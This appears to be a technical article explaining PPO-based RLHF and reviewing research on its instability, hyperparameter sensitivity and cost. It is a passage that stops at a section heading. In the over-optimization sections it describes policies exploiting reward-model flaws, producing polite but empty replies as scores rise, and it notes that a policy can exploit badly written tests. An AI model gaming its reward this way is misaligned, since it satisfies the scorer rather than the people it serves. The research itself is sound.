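# The instability and cost of PPO-based RLHF: sensitive training and expensive human rankings

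## How PPO-based RLHF works and where the complaints about it began

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer pays people to compare answers, trains a second model on their comparisons to score new answers, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The classic version uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, for the last step. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in the form that most later researchers copy or dispute.

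Researchers routinely complain that PPO training is unstable, complex and sensitive to its settings, and that the finely ranked human data behind it is expensive. Measurements of these problems are scarcer than the complaints, and interpreting them requires some knowledge of how the method works.

### One prompt through the three stages

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. One of their sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Such a model might well continue this with six more requests of the same sort, as if completing a web page of writing exercises. The three stages are meant to train it to answer with five useful ideas instead.

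The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A labeller writes a good answer to the career prompt, and training raises the probability the model gives each token of that answer. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors wrote answers like this, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

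In the second stage the SFT model writes several answers to the career prompt. Suppose one suggests finding a mentor, changing projects and three other concrete steps, while another offers five versions of "stay positive". A labeller prefers the concrete one, and the two answers with that label form a preference pair. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs for each prompt, and they did this for about 33,000 training prompts. The developers then trained a reward model on the pairs. It is a copy of the SFT model whose last layer they replaced, so that it takes in a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. Training minimizes this loss:

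$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. $D$ is the collection of human comparisons, and $E$ is the average over it. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, and $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters. $K$ is the number of answers the labeller ranked, so $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a probability.

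If the concrete answer scores one point above the "stay positive" answer, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the concrete one. The loss on this pair is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would correct the scores more strongly. This calculation assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every score therefore changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

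In the third stage the career prompt comes back without any human answer. (The PPO dataset held about 31,000 prompts and no labels at all.) The policy writes a new answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that PPO maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

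$R$ is the total reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score as before. $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer under the current policy, which has parameters $\phi$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. Averaged over many answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name "KL penalty". Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives an answer 150 times the probability that the reference model does. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the answer loses about half a point of reward.

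The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers like those the SFT model writes, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from such answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023), a study from Fudan University and ByteDance, gives a second purpose: the penalty keeps the policy varied, so that it does not settle too early on a single way of answering. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the training code can apply the penalty at each token, while the reward model's score comes only at the end.

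### One PPO iteration and its four models

PPO learns by trial and error because a language model writes by choosing discrete tokens. Ordinary training would calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters changes the reward, and adjust the parameters to follow that slope. The slope can't be calculated through a choice of token, because there are no intermediate values between one token and another.

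Each iteration begins with rollouts, in which the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the reference model supplies the probabilities needed for the KL penalty. An answer to the career prompt may run to 150 tokens but receives only one score, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to it. For this it uses the value model, also called the critic, which predicts the answer's final reward at each point in the text. Suppose it predicts 0.6 after two sensible ideas, but the prediction drops to 0.1 when the policy begins a third with "Quit". That token gets a negative advantage, meaning that it turned out worse than the value model predicted. PPO lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages and raises that of tokens with positive ones, and a clip limits how much a single round of rollouts can change these probabilities.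 PPO also trains the value model on the same rollouts to bring its predictions closer to the actual rewards.

| Model | What it does in an iteration | Where it starts from in InstructGPT | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | SFT model | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts the final reward from a partly written answer | Reward model | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | SFT model, then human comparisons | No |
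| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | No |

The two trained models depend on each other. The policy learns from the value model's predictions, while the value model learns to predict the results of a policy that keeps changing. The reward model is one of the two frozen models, so any mistake in it remains for the entire run, and PPO will train the policy to exploit that mistake if doing so raises the reward.

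### Four things "unstable" can mean

People use the word for at least four separate troubles, and evidence for one of them may tell nothing about the others.

Two training runs with the same code, data and settings can produce a good model and a poor one if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness in each run. Researchers can detect this variation only by repeating runs, which they seldom do when each run is expensive.

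Results can also depend on settings such as the learning rate or the KL coefficient $\beta$. That is true of every training method, so the complaint against PPO has to be that small changes in settings make large differences, or that the good range is narrow and moves from one task to the next. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which presents an alternative that fine-tunes the policy on its own best-scoring answers, reports a rare comparison of this kind. It compares the RAFT model with two PPO models, one with $\beta$ at 0.1 and one at 0.05. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred the RAFT answer to the first PPO model's by 66 to 14 and to the second's by only 44 to 32, with ties for the rest. These judgments suggest that $\beta$ has a large effect, but GPT-4's judgments of the same contests moved slightly the other way, from 65 to 32 to 69 to 28 in RAFT's favor. Without repeats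 over seeds, nobody can tell how much of either shift is chance.

A training run can collapse, meaning that the reward drops and stays low or the text degenerates. This can also happen without PPO. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy directly on ranked answers, with no reinforcement learning. When they removed two safeguards from their loss, the average reward in one experiment fell from 58.7 to 32.3, below the base model's 38.9.

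Over-optimization is the strangest of the four because the reward model's score keeps rising while people find the answers worse. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports an example using a different method, which trains the policy to give higher-ranked answers higher probabilities and normally learns from answers collected beforehand. When the policy instead generated new answers during training, as in PPO, the average reward jumped from about −1.0 to 0.34, and the policy produced friendly, empty replies full of thanks and offers of further help. Adding a KL penalty brought the reward back to −0.86 and made the replies reasonable again. The experiment did not use PPO; the failure came from optimizing hard against a learned reward with nothing to keep the policy near its starting point.

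A run of this last kind can be stable, with every seed drifting towards the same polite but empty responses, and a better optimizer would only make the model reach them sooner.

### What the 2023 papers measured

The complaint took its present wording over a few months in 2023, mostly from researchers proposing alternatives to PPO. RRHF and RAFT appeared in April. In May, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs with a supervised loss and needs neither a separate reward model nor rollouts. Preference Ranking Optimization followed in June.

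Some of the papers' complaints about PPO can be checked without an experiment. Standard PPO uses four models, which Yuan and colleagues compare with one or two for RRHF. The number of settings is also documented. Experiments are needed to establish whether PPO is sensitive to those settings or its runs are erratic, but the papers mostly assert these claims without testing them.

Yuan and colleagues state in their abstract that PPO is sensitive to hyperparameters. For their own PPO runs, they used settings that trlX, an open-source training library, had published for a different model with 6 billion parameters, and applied them to models with 7 billion. Starting from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, PPO and the standard version of RRHF reached the same average reward, −1.03. In human comparisons, RRHF had 27 wins, 25 losses and 48 ties against PPO. The borrowed settings seem to have worked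 fairly well in this case, but PPO did clearly worse than RRHF when starting from LLaMA, a base model without instruction tuning. The paper also reports rewards from three separate RRHF runs (−1.01, −1.02 and −1.05) but only one figure for PPO, so it doesn't show the spread in PPO's results that would test the complaint.

In the RAFT paper, Dong and colleagues plotted reward against perplexity, which here measures how badly the trained model predicts the preferred answers in the dataset. They found that PPO usually lost fluency quickly as its reward rose, while their own method's fluency held steady. They also left PPO's text-generation settings at the library's defaults because the KL estimate seemed to fail with more complicated ones. This is a first-hand sign of sensitivity, though they mention it only in passing and give no numbers. Their PPO baseline was handicapped, because they lacked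 the memory to train the full model and instead used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and because they searched over only three KL coefficients and two learning rates. In their main comparison, the RAFT model ended with a reward of 2.29, against 2.08 for the PPO model.

Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure". Their experiments compare the quality of finished models, and DPO did as well as PPO or better. PPO's summaries got much worse at higher sampling temperatures, which make word choice more random. This is a weakness of the finished model and does not show that training was unstable.

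"Direct Preference Optimization" gives a theoretical reason for the instability, and it is the most specific account in these four papers. Some prompts attract high scores whatever the answer, and others low ones. Subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt would leave the best possible policy unchanged, since the constant is the same for every answer to that prompt. Without the subtraction, the policy's updates can become very noisy. For example, even a mediocre answer to an easy prompt earns a high reward, so the update makes its tokens more likely. The exact constant is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. PPO therefore relies on a learned value model, which can be hard to train, or on a rough estimate such as the score of one human-written answer. The constant cancels out in DPO's loss. The argument is sound in identifying a way PPO could fail, but the paper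 has no experiment that isolates this term, so it doesn't show how often or how badly PPO fails for this reason.

Song and colleagues attribute "complexity, instability, and sensitivity to hyperparameters" to RLHF, but they report only final scores. On the standard dataset, their RLHF baseline reached a reward of 48.93, compared with 48.83 for plain supervised fine-tuning and 55.35 for their own method. Without more than the final scores, the baseline's gain of a tenth of a point over supervised fine-tuning could reflect either the difficulty of running PPO or a lack of careful tuning.

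The same paper is a typical example of the other complaint, that human rankings are expensive. Song and colleagues wanted rankings of more than two answers but called sorting them by hand slow and costly, so they had a reward model do it. They give no figure for the cost of human sorting. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, had asked labellers to rank up to nine answers to collect comparisons faster.

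The main experiments in these four papers include no set of PPO runs that differ only in their seed, and no count of failed runs. The authors may well have had bad experiences with PPO that many practitioners would recognise, but they mostly published comparisons of end results in which PPO was the rival method.

Zheng and colleagues make the most detailed of these complaints, but unlike the others, they wanted to repair PPO. In almost the same words as Song and colleagues, they write that training language models this way often ends in repeated failure. They blame sparse reward and a space of possible word sequences too large to explore well. They then compared many ways of implementing PPO and monitored the training. In their experience, the reward and the loss are poor indicators of whether a run is healthy, and the length of the answers, their perplexity and the KL divergence from the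 SFT model are better ones. They identify limits on how far the policy may move as the key to stable training. They combined the choices that worked into a version called PPO-max, tested it on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and claim that careful implementation relieves much of the trouble.

### A citation from machine translation

Dong and colleagues state that PPO is generally much less stable than supervised learning, citing *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019). Later papers often cite it for the same claim. The cited paper studies German-to-English translation and involves no human feedback, reward model or PPO. Its algorithms are REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that samples tokens and raises their probability in proportion to the reward, and contrastive minimum risk training, a related method that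 was popular in translation.

Choshen and colleagues mainly found that REINFORCE learns slowly. They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, using starting probabilities from a real translation system and giving the highest reward to one correct token. REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had barely risen after a million steps. This is because the algorithm learns from the tokens the model samples, and a trained model seldom samples tokens other than those it already rates as highly probable. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside its top three about half the time.

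They then trained the full translation system, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, which carries no information, the score rose to 30.72. Most of the gain apparently came from the model assigning higher probability to outputs that were already its most likely ones.

This is a serious criticism of reinforcement learning for translation as people practised it in 2019, but it is weak support for the claim that PPO is unstable. Choshen and colleagues describe their small improvement as "very stable" across trials and pretrained models, which is close to the opposite of what the citation suggests. The exploration problem may still apply to PPO, which also learns only from what its policy samples. But that would make PPO slow, or limit it to improving answers that the SFT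 model could nearly give already, and these are different problems from collapse or sensitivity to seeds and settings.

A better early source for the complaint is *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018), which says that instability makes reinforcement learning hard to carry out in large translation systems. Reinforcement learning on text therefore had this reputation before RLHF was used for chat assistants and before PPO became the usual method. Even in the InstructGPT paper, when Ouyang and colleagues explain why they chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters over one with 175 billion, the instability they describe is in training the larger reward model, which they found could be unstable, and not in PPO.

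### PPO in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still make this complaint. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with less complexity and better training stability than RLHF, in much the same terms as the papers of 2023. PPO is now also used for training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Open research projects have trained reasoning models this way with PPO. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, trained its R1 model of January 2025 with group relative policy optimization, a close relative that keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value model. The largest laboratories seldom publish the algorithms behind their newest models, so it is hard for outsiders to know how much of their training in 2026 uses PPO.

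In this kind of training, the check replaces the learned reward model. This removes the best-known source of over-optimization, although a policy can still exploit a badly written test. Training still uses rollouts, advantages and policy updates, and reasoning answers can run to thousands of tokens, with one reward at the end.

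## The policy update and the settings it is sensitive to

PPO updates the policy several times on each batch of rollouts because generating text is slow. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the answers, so each further update uses slightly more outdated data. PPO's clip is meant to keep the policy from moving too far based on this data. Experiments on language models suggest that the clip matters less for stability than other settings, especially the KL penalty, the batch size and the way the code rescales rewards and advantages.

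### The clipped objective, with numbers

For each token in the batch, PPO divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the old policy, the copy that wrote the batch:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then changes the policy to maximize

$$L(\phi) = E_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

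Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the answer to prompt $x$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and $E_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch. The clip range $\epsilon$ is often 0.2, in which case the clip function turns any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8. The old policy changes at every iteration, unlike the frozen reference model.

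Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. PPO takes the smaller, 1.2, which stays the same however much further the probability rises, so the token stops influencing the update. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and PPO takes −1.3, the unclipped term. This term still changes with the probability, so the next update pushes the probability back down. If the ratio has instead fallen below the clipping range, the token stops influencing the update when its advantage is negative, and the update pushes its probability back up when its advantage is positive.

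| Change in probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | What the token adds to the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.13 | 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Nothing |
| 0.10 to 0.13 | 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | A push down |
| 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Nothing |
| 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | A push up |

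This asymmetry is deliberate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that the objective ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that without the minimum, a token whose ratio had moved the wrong way, past the edge of the clip range, would lose its gradient and so would not be corrected.

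A token's probability can move the wrong way because all tokens share the same parameters. An update that makes "mentor" more likely in one answer may also make a bad token more likely in another. This is one reason the clip limits only some harmful steps. It stops the objective from rewarding a token's further movement in the direction of its advantage, but it doesn't prevent that movement. Every ratio starts an iteration at 1, so the first update on a batch involves no clipping, and a single large step can take a ratio straight to 1.5. From then on the token's own term is flat and doesn't bring the ratio back, while updates for other tokens may carry it further.

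The term for a bad token that has become more likely also has no lower limit. If the probability of a token with an advantage of −1 goes from 0.01 to 0.10, the ratio is 10 and the term is −10. The corrective gradient is proportional to the ratio, so it is ten times as strong as at the start of the iteration. Clipping leaves these large gradients in place. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that clipping shrinks large gradients and makes gradient estimates less noisy, but this is true only where clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient.

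The clip measures movement only from the old policy, which changes at every iteration. A token's probability can rise by the full 20% in each of ten iterations, from 0.01 to about 0.06, without leaving the clip range. If the advantages behind those steps are wrong, the clip only slows the policy's movement in the wrong direction. Only the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved in total from its starting point.

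### The experiments in "Secrets of RLHF"

Zheng and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model that had already been through SFT, using a random subset of their Chinese prompts. The policy generated 128 answers in each iteration, and each update used 32. To save computing time, they stopped runs once they could compare the variants.

With plain PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising. But the answers grew longer and more uniform, and neither human judges nor GPT-4 found them correspondingly better. Zheng and colleagues call this over-optimization "pattern collapse", even though the reward never falls. So when they describe a variant as stable, they mostly mean that answer length, perplexity and KL divergence level off.

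Zheng and colleagues began with the rewards. Reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running estimate of how much rewards vary, made no visible difference to training. Reward normalization and clipping subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation and cuts off values beyond a threshold $\delta$. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation 1.5, an answer scoring 5 gets a normalized reward of 2, and with $\delta$ at 0.3 the policy receives only 0.3. An outstanding answer, or one that exploits a flaw in the reward model, then gets no more reward than a fairly good one. This stabilized training for a while, but even with $\delta$ at 0.3 the warning measures kept rising slowly, which they take as a sign that longer training would lead to the same failure. Looser thresholds allowed more drift and higher rewards late in the run, but not necessarily better answers.

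Normalizing and clipping the advantages instead of the rewards had a similar effect, but the clipping threshold was harder to choose. Some changes also interfered with each other, particularly those to the advantages and to the value model's loss. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise normalizing and clipping the rewards, and not combining several such changes.

The KL penalty kept training stable for longer. With a weight of 0.05, it visibly corrected the later part of training, where the other variants had drifted, and it allowed longer runs. Answers improved considerably while the KL divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero. When Zheng and colleagues varied the weight, each weaker penalty gave a higher reward and let the policy move further from its starting point. All the weights left some fluctuation at the start of training. They could remove it by also fixing the old policy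 in the ratio at the reference model, but this made the final policy worse.

They also tested an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many tokens. It was the only other constraint that gave lasting stability. The policy can keep increasing the bonus by making its word choice more random, so the code needs a threshold at which the bonus stops. Changing this threshold by only 10% made training fail. This is the clearest direct measurement of sensitivity in the paper, but many versions of PPO leave the bonus out. A well-tuned bonus had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, so they recommend the penalty.

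Clipping distinguishes PPO from older methods, but the clip range $\epsilon$ had little effect here, and clipping did not stabilize training the way the KL penalty did. The policy's learning rate was only $5\times10^{-7}$, and splitting 128 answers into groups of 32 gives four updates per pass through the batch. With so few small steps, most tokens may never reach the edge of the range.

The starting policy mattered a great deal, because PPO has little to learn from when a model seldom writes a good answer. When Zheng and colleagues skipped SFT and began PPO from the pretrained model, the policy lost much of its ability to write coherent language and earned lower rewards than a policy that had been through SFT.

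PPO-max puts together the choices that worked:

- It normalizes and clips rewards, using the average and variance of past rewards.
- It adds a KL penalty at each token.
- It starts the value model from the reward model and trains it before the policy begins to change.
- It clips the value model's loss and limits the overall size of each gradient.
- It keeps only a small store of old rollouts.
- It mixes in ordinary language-model training on pretraining text, as InstructGPT did, to preserve general abilities.

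Zheng and colleagues ran this recipe for 10,000 steps without the earlier failure. On English prompts that test harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%. On prompts that test helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

These comparisons show that the recipe improves on SFT, but not how much it improves on plain PPO stopped before it collapses. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best results should come before that point, and they say they aimed more for stability than for final quality. The experiments are better at distinguishing brief from lasting stability, though the smaller differences are uncertain because there is no measure of how much the curves vary between seeds.

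Reward normalization also failed for Kutalev and Markoff (2024), who trained models of 7 and 29 billion parameters in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. When they normalized rewards with a moving average and standard deviation, as Zheng and colleagues proposed, training often diverged suddenly. Normalizing the advantages within each batch worked much better, which is nearly the reverse of the earlier advice.

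Normalizing the advantages can also harm the policy late in training, once it has stopped improving. Suppose all the advantages in a batch lie within 0.02 of zero and are mostly noise. Dividing them by their standard deviation stretches them back to a typical size of 1, so the policy keeps taking full-sized steps in random directions. Kutalev and Markoff saw the policy gradually deteriorate and had to stop training early or lower the learning rate.

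They describe borrowing only one part of PPO-max, so their experience doesn't refute the full recipe. Their set-up also differed, because they saved memory by representing the policy, value model and reward model as small sets of added weights on one shared base model.

### How strong the KL penalty has to be

Zheng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work at Anthropic, which used a KL weight of 0.001 and, according to Zheng and colleagues, found no significant effect. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model is 20 for some answer. At a weight of 0.001, the answer loses 0.02 points of reward, which in the Bradley–Terry model is the difference between a 50% and a 50.5% chance that a labeller prefers it. At 0.05, it loses a full point, the difference between 50% and 73%. A penalty as small as Anthropic's could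 hardly have done much, so its lack of effect is little evidence about a penalty fifty times as strong.

Anthropic could manage with almost no penalty when Zheng and colleagues could not, and the reason remains unexplained. The penalty weight alone isn't enough to explain the difference, because the size and quality of the models, the length of training and the scale of the rewards may all have differed.

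Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) separately found a threshold near the same value in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They were studying how RLHF makes models forget other skills, and needed good PPO runs for comparison. Their appendix describes their attempts to get these runs with OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and TRL, a widely used open-source library. Lowering the penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. They saw this pattern over more than 20 independent runs.

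When Lin and colleagues' model collapsed, it suddenly refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence, its answers became shorter and its reward dropped. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the answers grew longer and the reward rose during the collapse, so a developer who watches only for falling reward would miss it.

There is also evidence against any fixed threshold. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests four weights on two tasks. One is a dialogue task based on Anthropic's public preference data, scored with a reward model that was not used in training. The other is APPS, a set of programming problems, scored by the share that at least one of five generated programs solves.

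| KL weight | Dialogue, 7B model (reward) | APPS, 13B model (solved) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | 13.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 14.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 15.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 14.9% |

Removing the penalty hurt results only slightly on both tasks. Doubling its weight from 0.1 to 0.2 hurt dialogue results much more than removing the penalty did, but had little effect on APPS.

These figures don't rule out a collapse, however. Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation result from each run, so a run that peaked and then collapsed would still score well in the table. Their findings may differ from Lin and colleagues' partly because the two groups reported different things. A developer who saves checkpoints and tests them often can tolerate late collapses, but will waste some computing time.

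### Batch size and advantage normalization

In their main experiment on PPO, Xu and colleagues investigated why it so often did badly in academic comparisons. Starting from a baseline with a batch size of 64, they added three changes cumulatively. They first normalized the advantages, then enlarged the batch, for which their default was 512 answers. Finally, they updated the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's parameters. The KL penalty then measures how far the policy has moved from its recent state, so it restrains the policy less over a long run.

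The dialogue experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The programming experiments used Code Llama with 34 billion, on APPS and on CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems. In the table, "solved in 5" is the share of problems for which at least one of five programs works, and the other columns give that share for 10 and 1,000 programs.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory, solved in 5 | APPS interview, solved in 5 | APPS competition, solved in 5 | CodeContest, solved in 10 | CodeContest, solved in 1,000 |
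|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO, batch 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.4% |

On dialogue, the baseline already achieved most of the gain over SFT, and the three changes together added only 0.012. A researcher who tested PPO on this task alone would conclude that it isn't very sensitive to these settings. On APPS, however, the same baseline solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, and about a quarter as many interview-level problems.

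On CodeContest, the baseline beat SFT with ten attempts per problem, but with a thousand it solved only 7.7% of problems, compared with SFT's 12.0%. The policy had probably settled on a narrower range of programs, so extra attempts produced fewer new approaches.

Xu and colleagues attribute the largest benefit to the larger batch, especially on programming tasks, but their own figures suggest that advantage normalization helped at least as much. At a batch size of 64, normalization alone brought the introductory score from 18.0% back to 38.1%, almost the SFT level, and the larger batch added another 4.2 points. Normalization was added first, so it may get credit for gains that the larger batch could also have produced. Still, the loss at batch size 64 evidently comes from combining a small batch with unnormalized advantages, not from the small batch alone.

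In a separate series of runs with the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, results on APPS rose consistently with batch size at all three levels of difficulty. The reward may explain this, since a program earned 10 points if it passed all the tests and nothing otherwise. If one program in 50 passes, a batch of 64 contains 1.3 successes on average, and about a quarter of such batches contain none. A batch of 512 contains about ten on average and almost always at least one. In dialogue, every answer receives a graded score, so the policy can learn something about which answers are better even from a small batch.

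Lin and colleagues got a different result when they searched over batch sizes, meaning the number of answers the policy writes before training on them. Training was unstable with batches of 128 and of 2,048, and they settled on 512. Each update used 32 answers, and training went through the whole batch twice, so a batch of 512 gave 32 updates. If updates in the other trials also used 32 answers, a batch of 2,048 gave 128 updates on answers from the same old policy. By the last of those updates, the policy may differ a good deal from the one that wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues also used 512 answers by default, but they split them into four groups of 128, so a pass through the batch took only four updates.

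Lin and colleagues don't say why the large batch failed, so this explanation is inferred from the settings. If it is right, they don't really disagree with Xu and colleagues about batch size. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which answers are good, as long as the developer also averages over more answers in each update. Collecting more answers and taking many more small steps on them also adds staleness.

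Even with their best settings, Lin and colleagues could not prevent every failure. They ran three seeds and kept the best model. They also tried higher and lower learning rates for the value model, whose loss shot up before or during each collapse, but this made little difference. Finally, they borrowed a method from large-model pretraining. They saved the models at every iteration, and when a run collapsed, they went back three iterations, reset the value model and trained it alone for one iteration before resuming policy training. Training usually collapsed again after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the policy had reached a much higher reward. This is an unusually concrete account of PPO's instability in practice, although it covers only one small model and one library.

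### Why good settings don't carry over

The groups' settings are hard to compare directly. The policy's learning rate, for example, varies twentyfold between them.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | Mainly 7B | 3B | 7B to 34B |
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Answers per batch | 128 | 512 | 512 |
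| Answers per update | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| KL weight | 0.05 found critical | Collapse below 0.05 | 0.1 by default, 0 also usable |

Zheng and colleagues' stable recipe used a batch of 128 answers, a size that was among the unstable settings in Lin and colleagues' search. Zheng and colleagues also used half the learning rate and clipped their rewards, and either could compensate for a noisier batch. Settings that limit how far the policy moves can partly substitute for one another, so a search that varies one of them finds a good range only for the fixed values of the others.

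The effect of the KL weight depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward and the weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues give a correct program a reward of 10, so a weight of 0.1 in their setup is as strong as a weight of 0.01 would be if a correct program earned 1 point. Reward models also differ in scale, so a weight of 0.05 copied from a paper without its reward normalization gives a penalty of a different strength.

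The purpose of the penalty also depends on the task. With a learned reward model, it keeps the policy close to the kind of answer the reward model was trained to judge. When tests check the programs, a solution can be correct even if the SFT model was unlikely to write it, so a strong penalty may only limit the policy's improvement. This fits the results for the moving reference model, which raised the share of APPS interview problems solved from 14.6% to 18.0% but improved the dialogue reward by just 0.002.

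A developer with a new model or task therefore can't safely reuse published settings and has to run a new search. This is a large part of what practitioners mean when they call PPO sensitive. But these experiments don't show that PPO is more sensitive than its competitors, because none of them included an equally broad search over another method's settings.

### KL penalties, clip ranges and batch sizes since 2025

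The best-documented recipes of 2025 train models on mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards, and several have weakened or dropped the KL penalty. DeepSeek kept one for R1, with a weight of only 0.001. The open project Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO with a value model but no KL penalty, and its developers reported that training went better without it.

DAPO, a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that has no value model, also drops the penalty. It keeps the lower limit of the clip range at 0.8 but raises the upper one to 1.28. Its developers argue that the usual upper limit of 1.2 holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit when its probability rises to 0.012, whereas a token at 0.90 can never reach it because its probability would have to exceed 1. When they added this change, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 36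 to 38 points. They use large batches, with 16 answers to each of 512 prompts.

Researchers have therefore retested some of these settings, but without a learned reward model. The success of these recipes is compatible with the collapses that Zheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues saw at low KL weights, and leaves open whether a current chat model trained on human preferences would still collapse at KL weights below 0.05. Kutalev and Markoff used a learned reward more recently than those two groups, but they compared ways of normalizing rewards and advantages and did not report a search over KL weights, clip ranges or batch sizes.

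## The value model and how its errors spread

PPO computes its advantages from the value model's predictions, so a wrong prediction leads to a wrong policy update. In the usual version of PPO, the value model also learns partly from its own predictions, so an error at one token can spread to the tokens before it.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers traced several collapses in PPO training to the value model. Most of their experiments used verifiable rewards and long answers, so the findings apply only partly to RLHF.

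### From one score to hundreds of advantages
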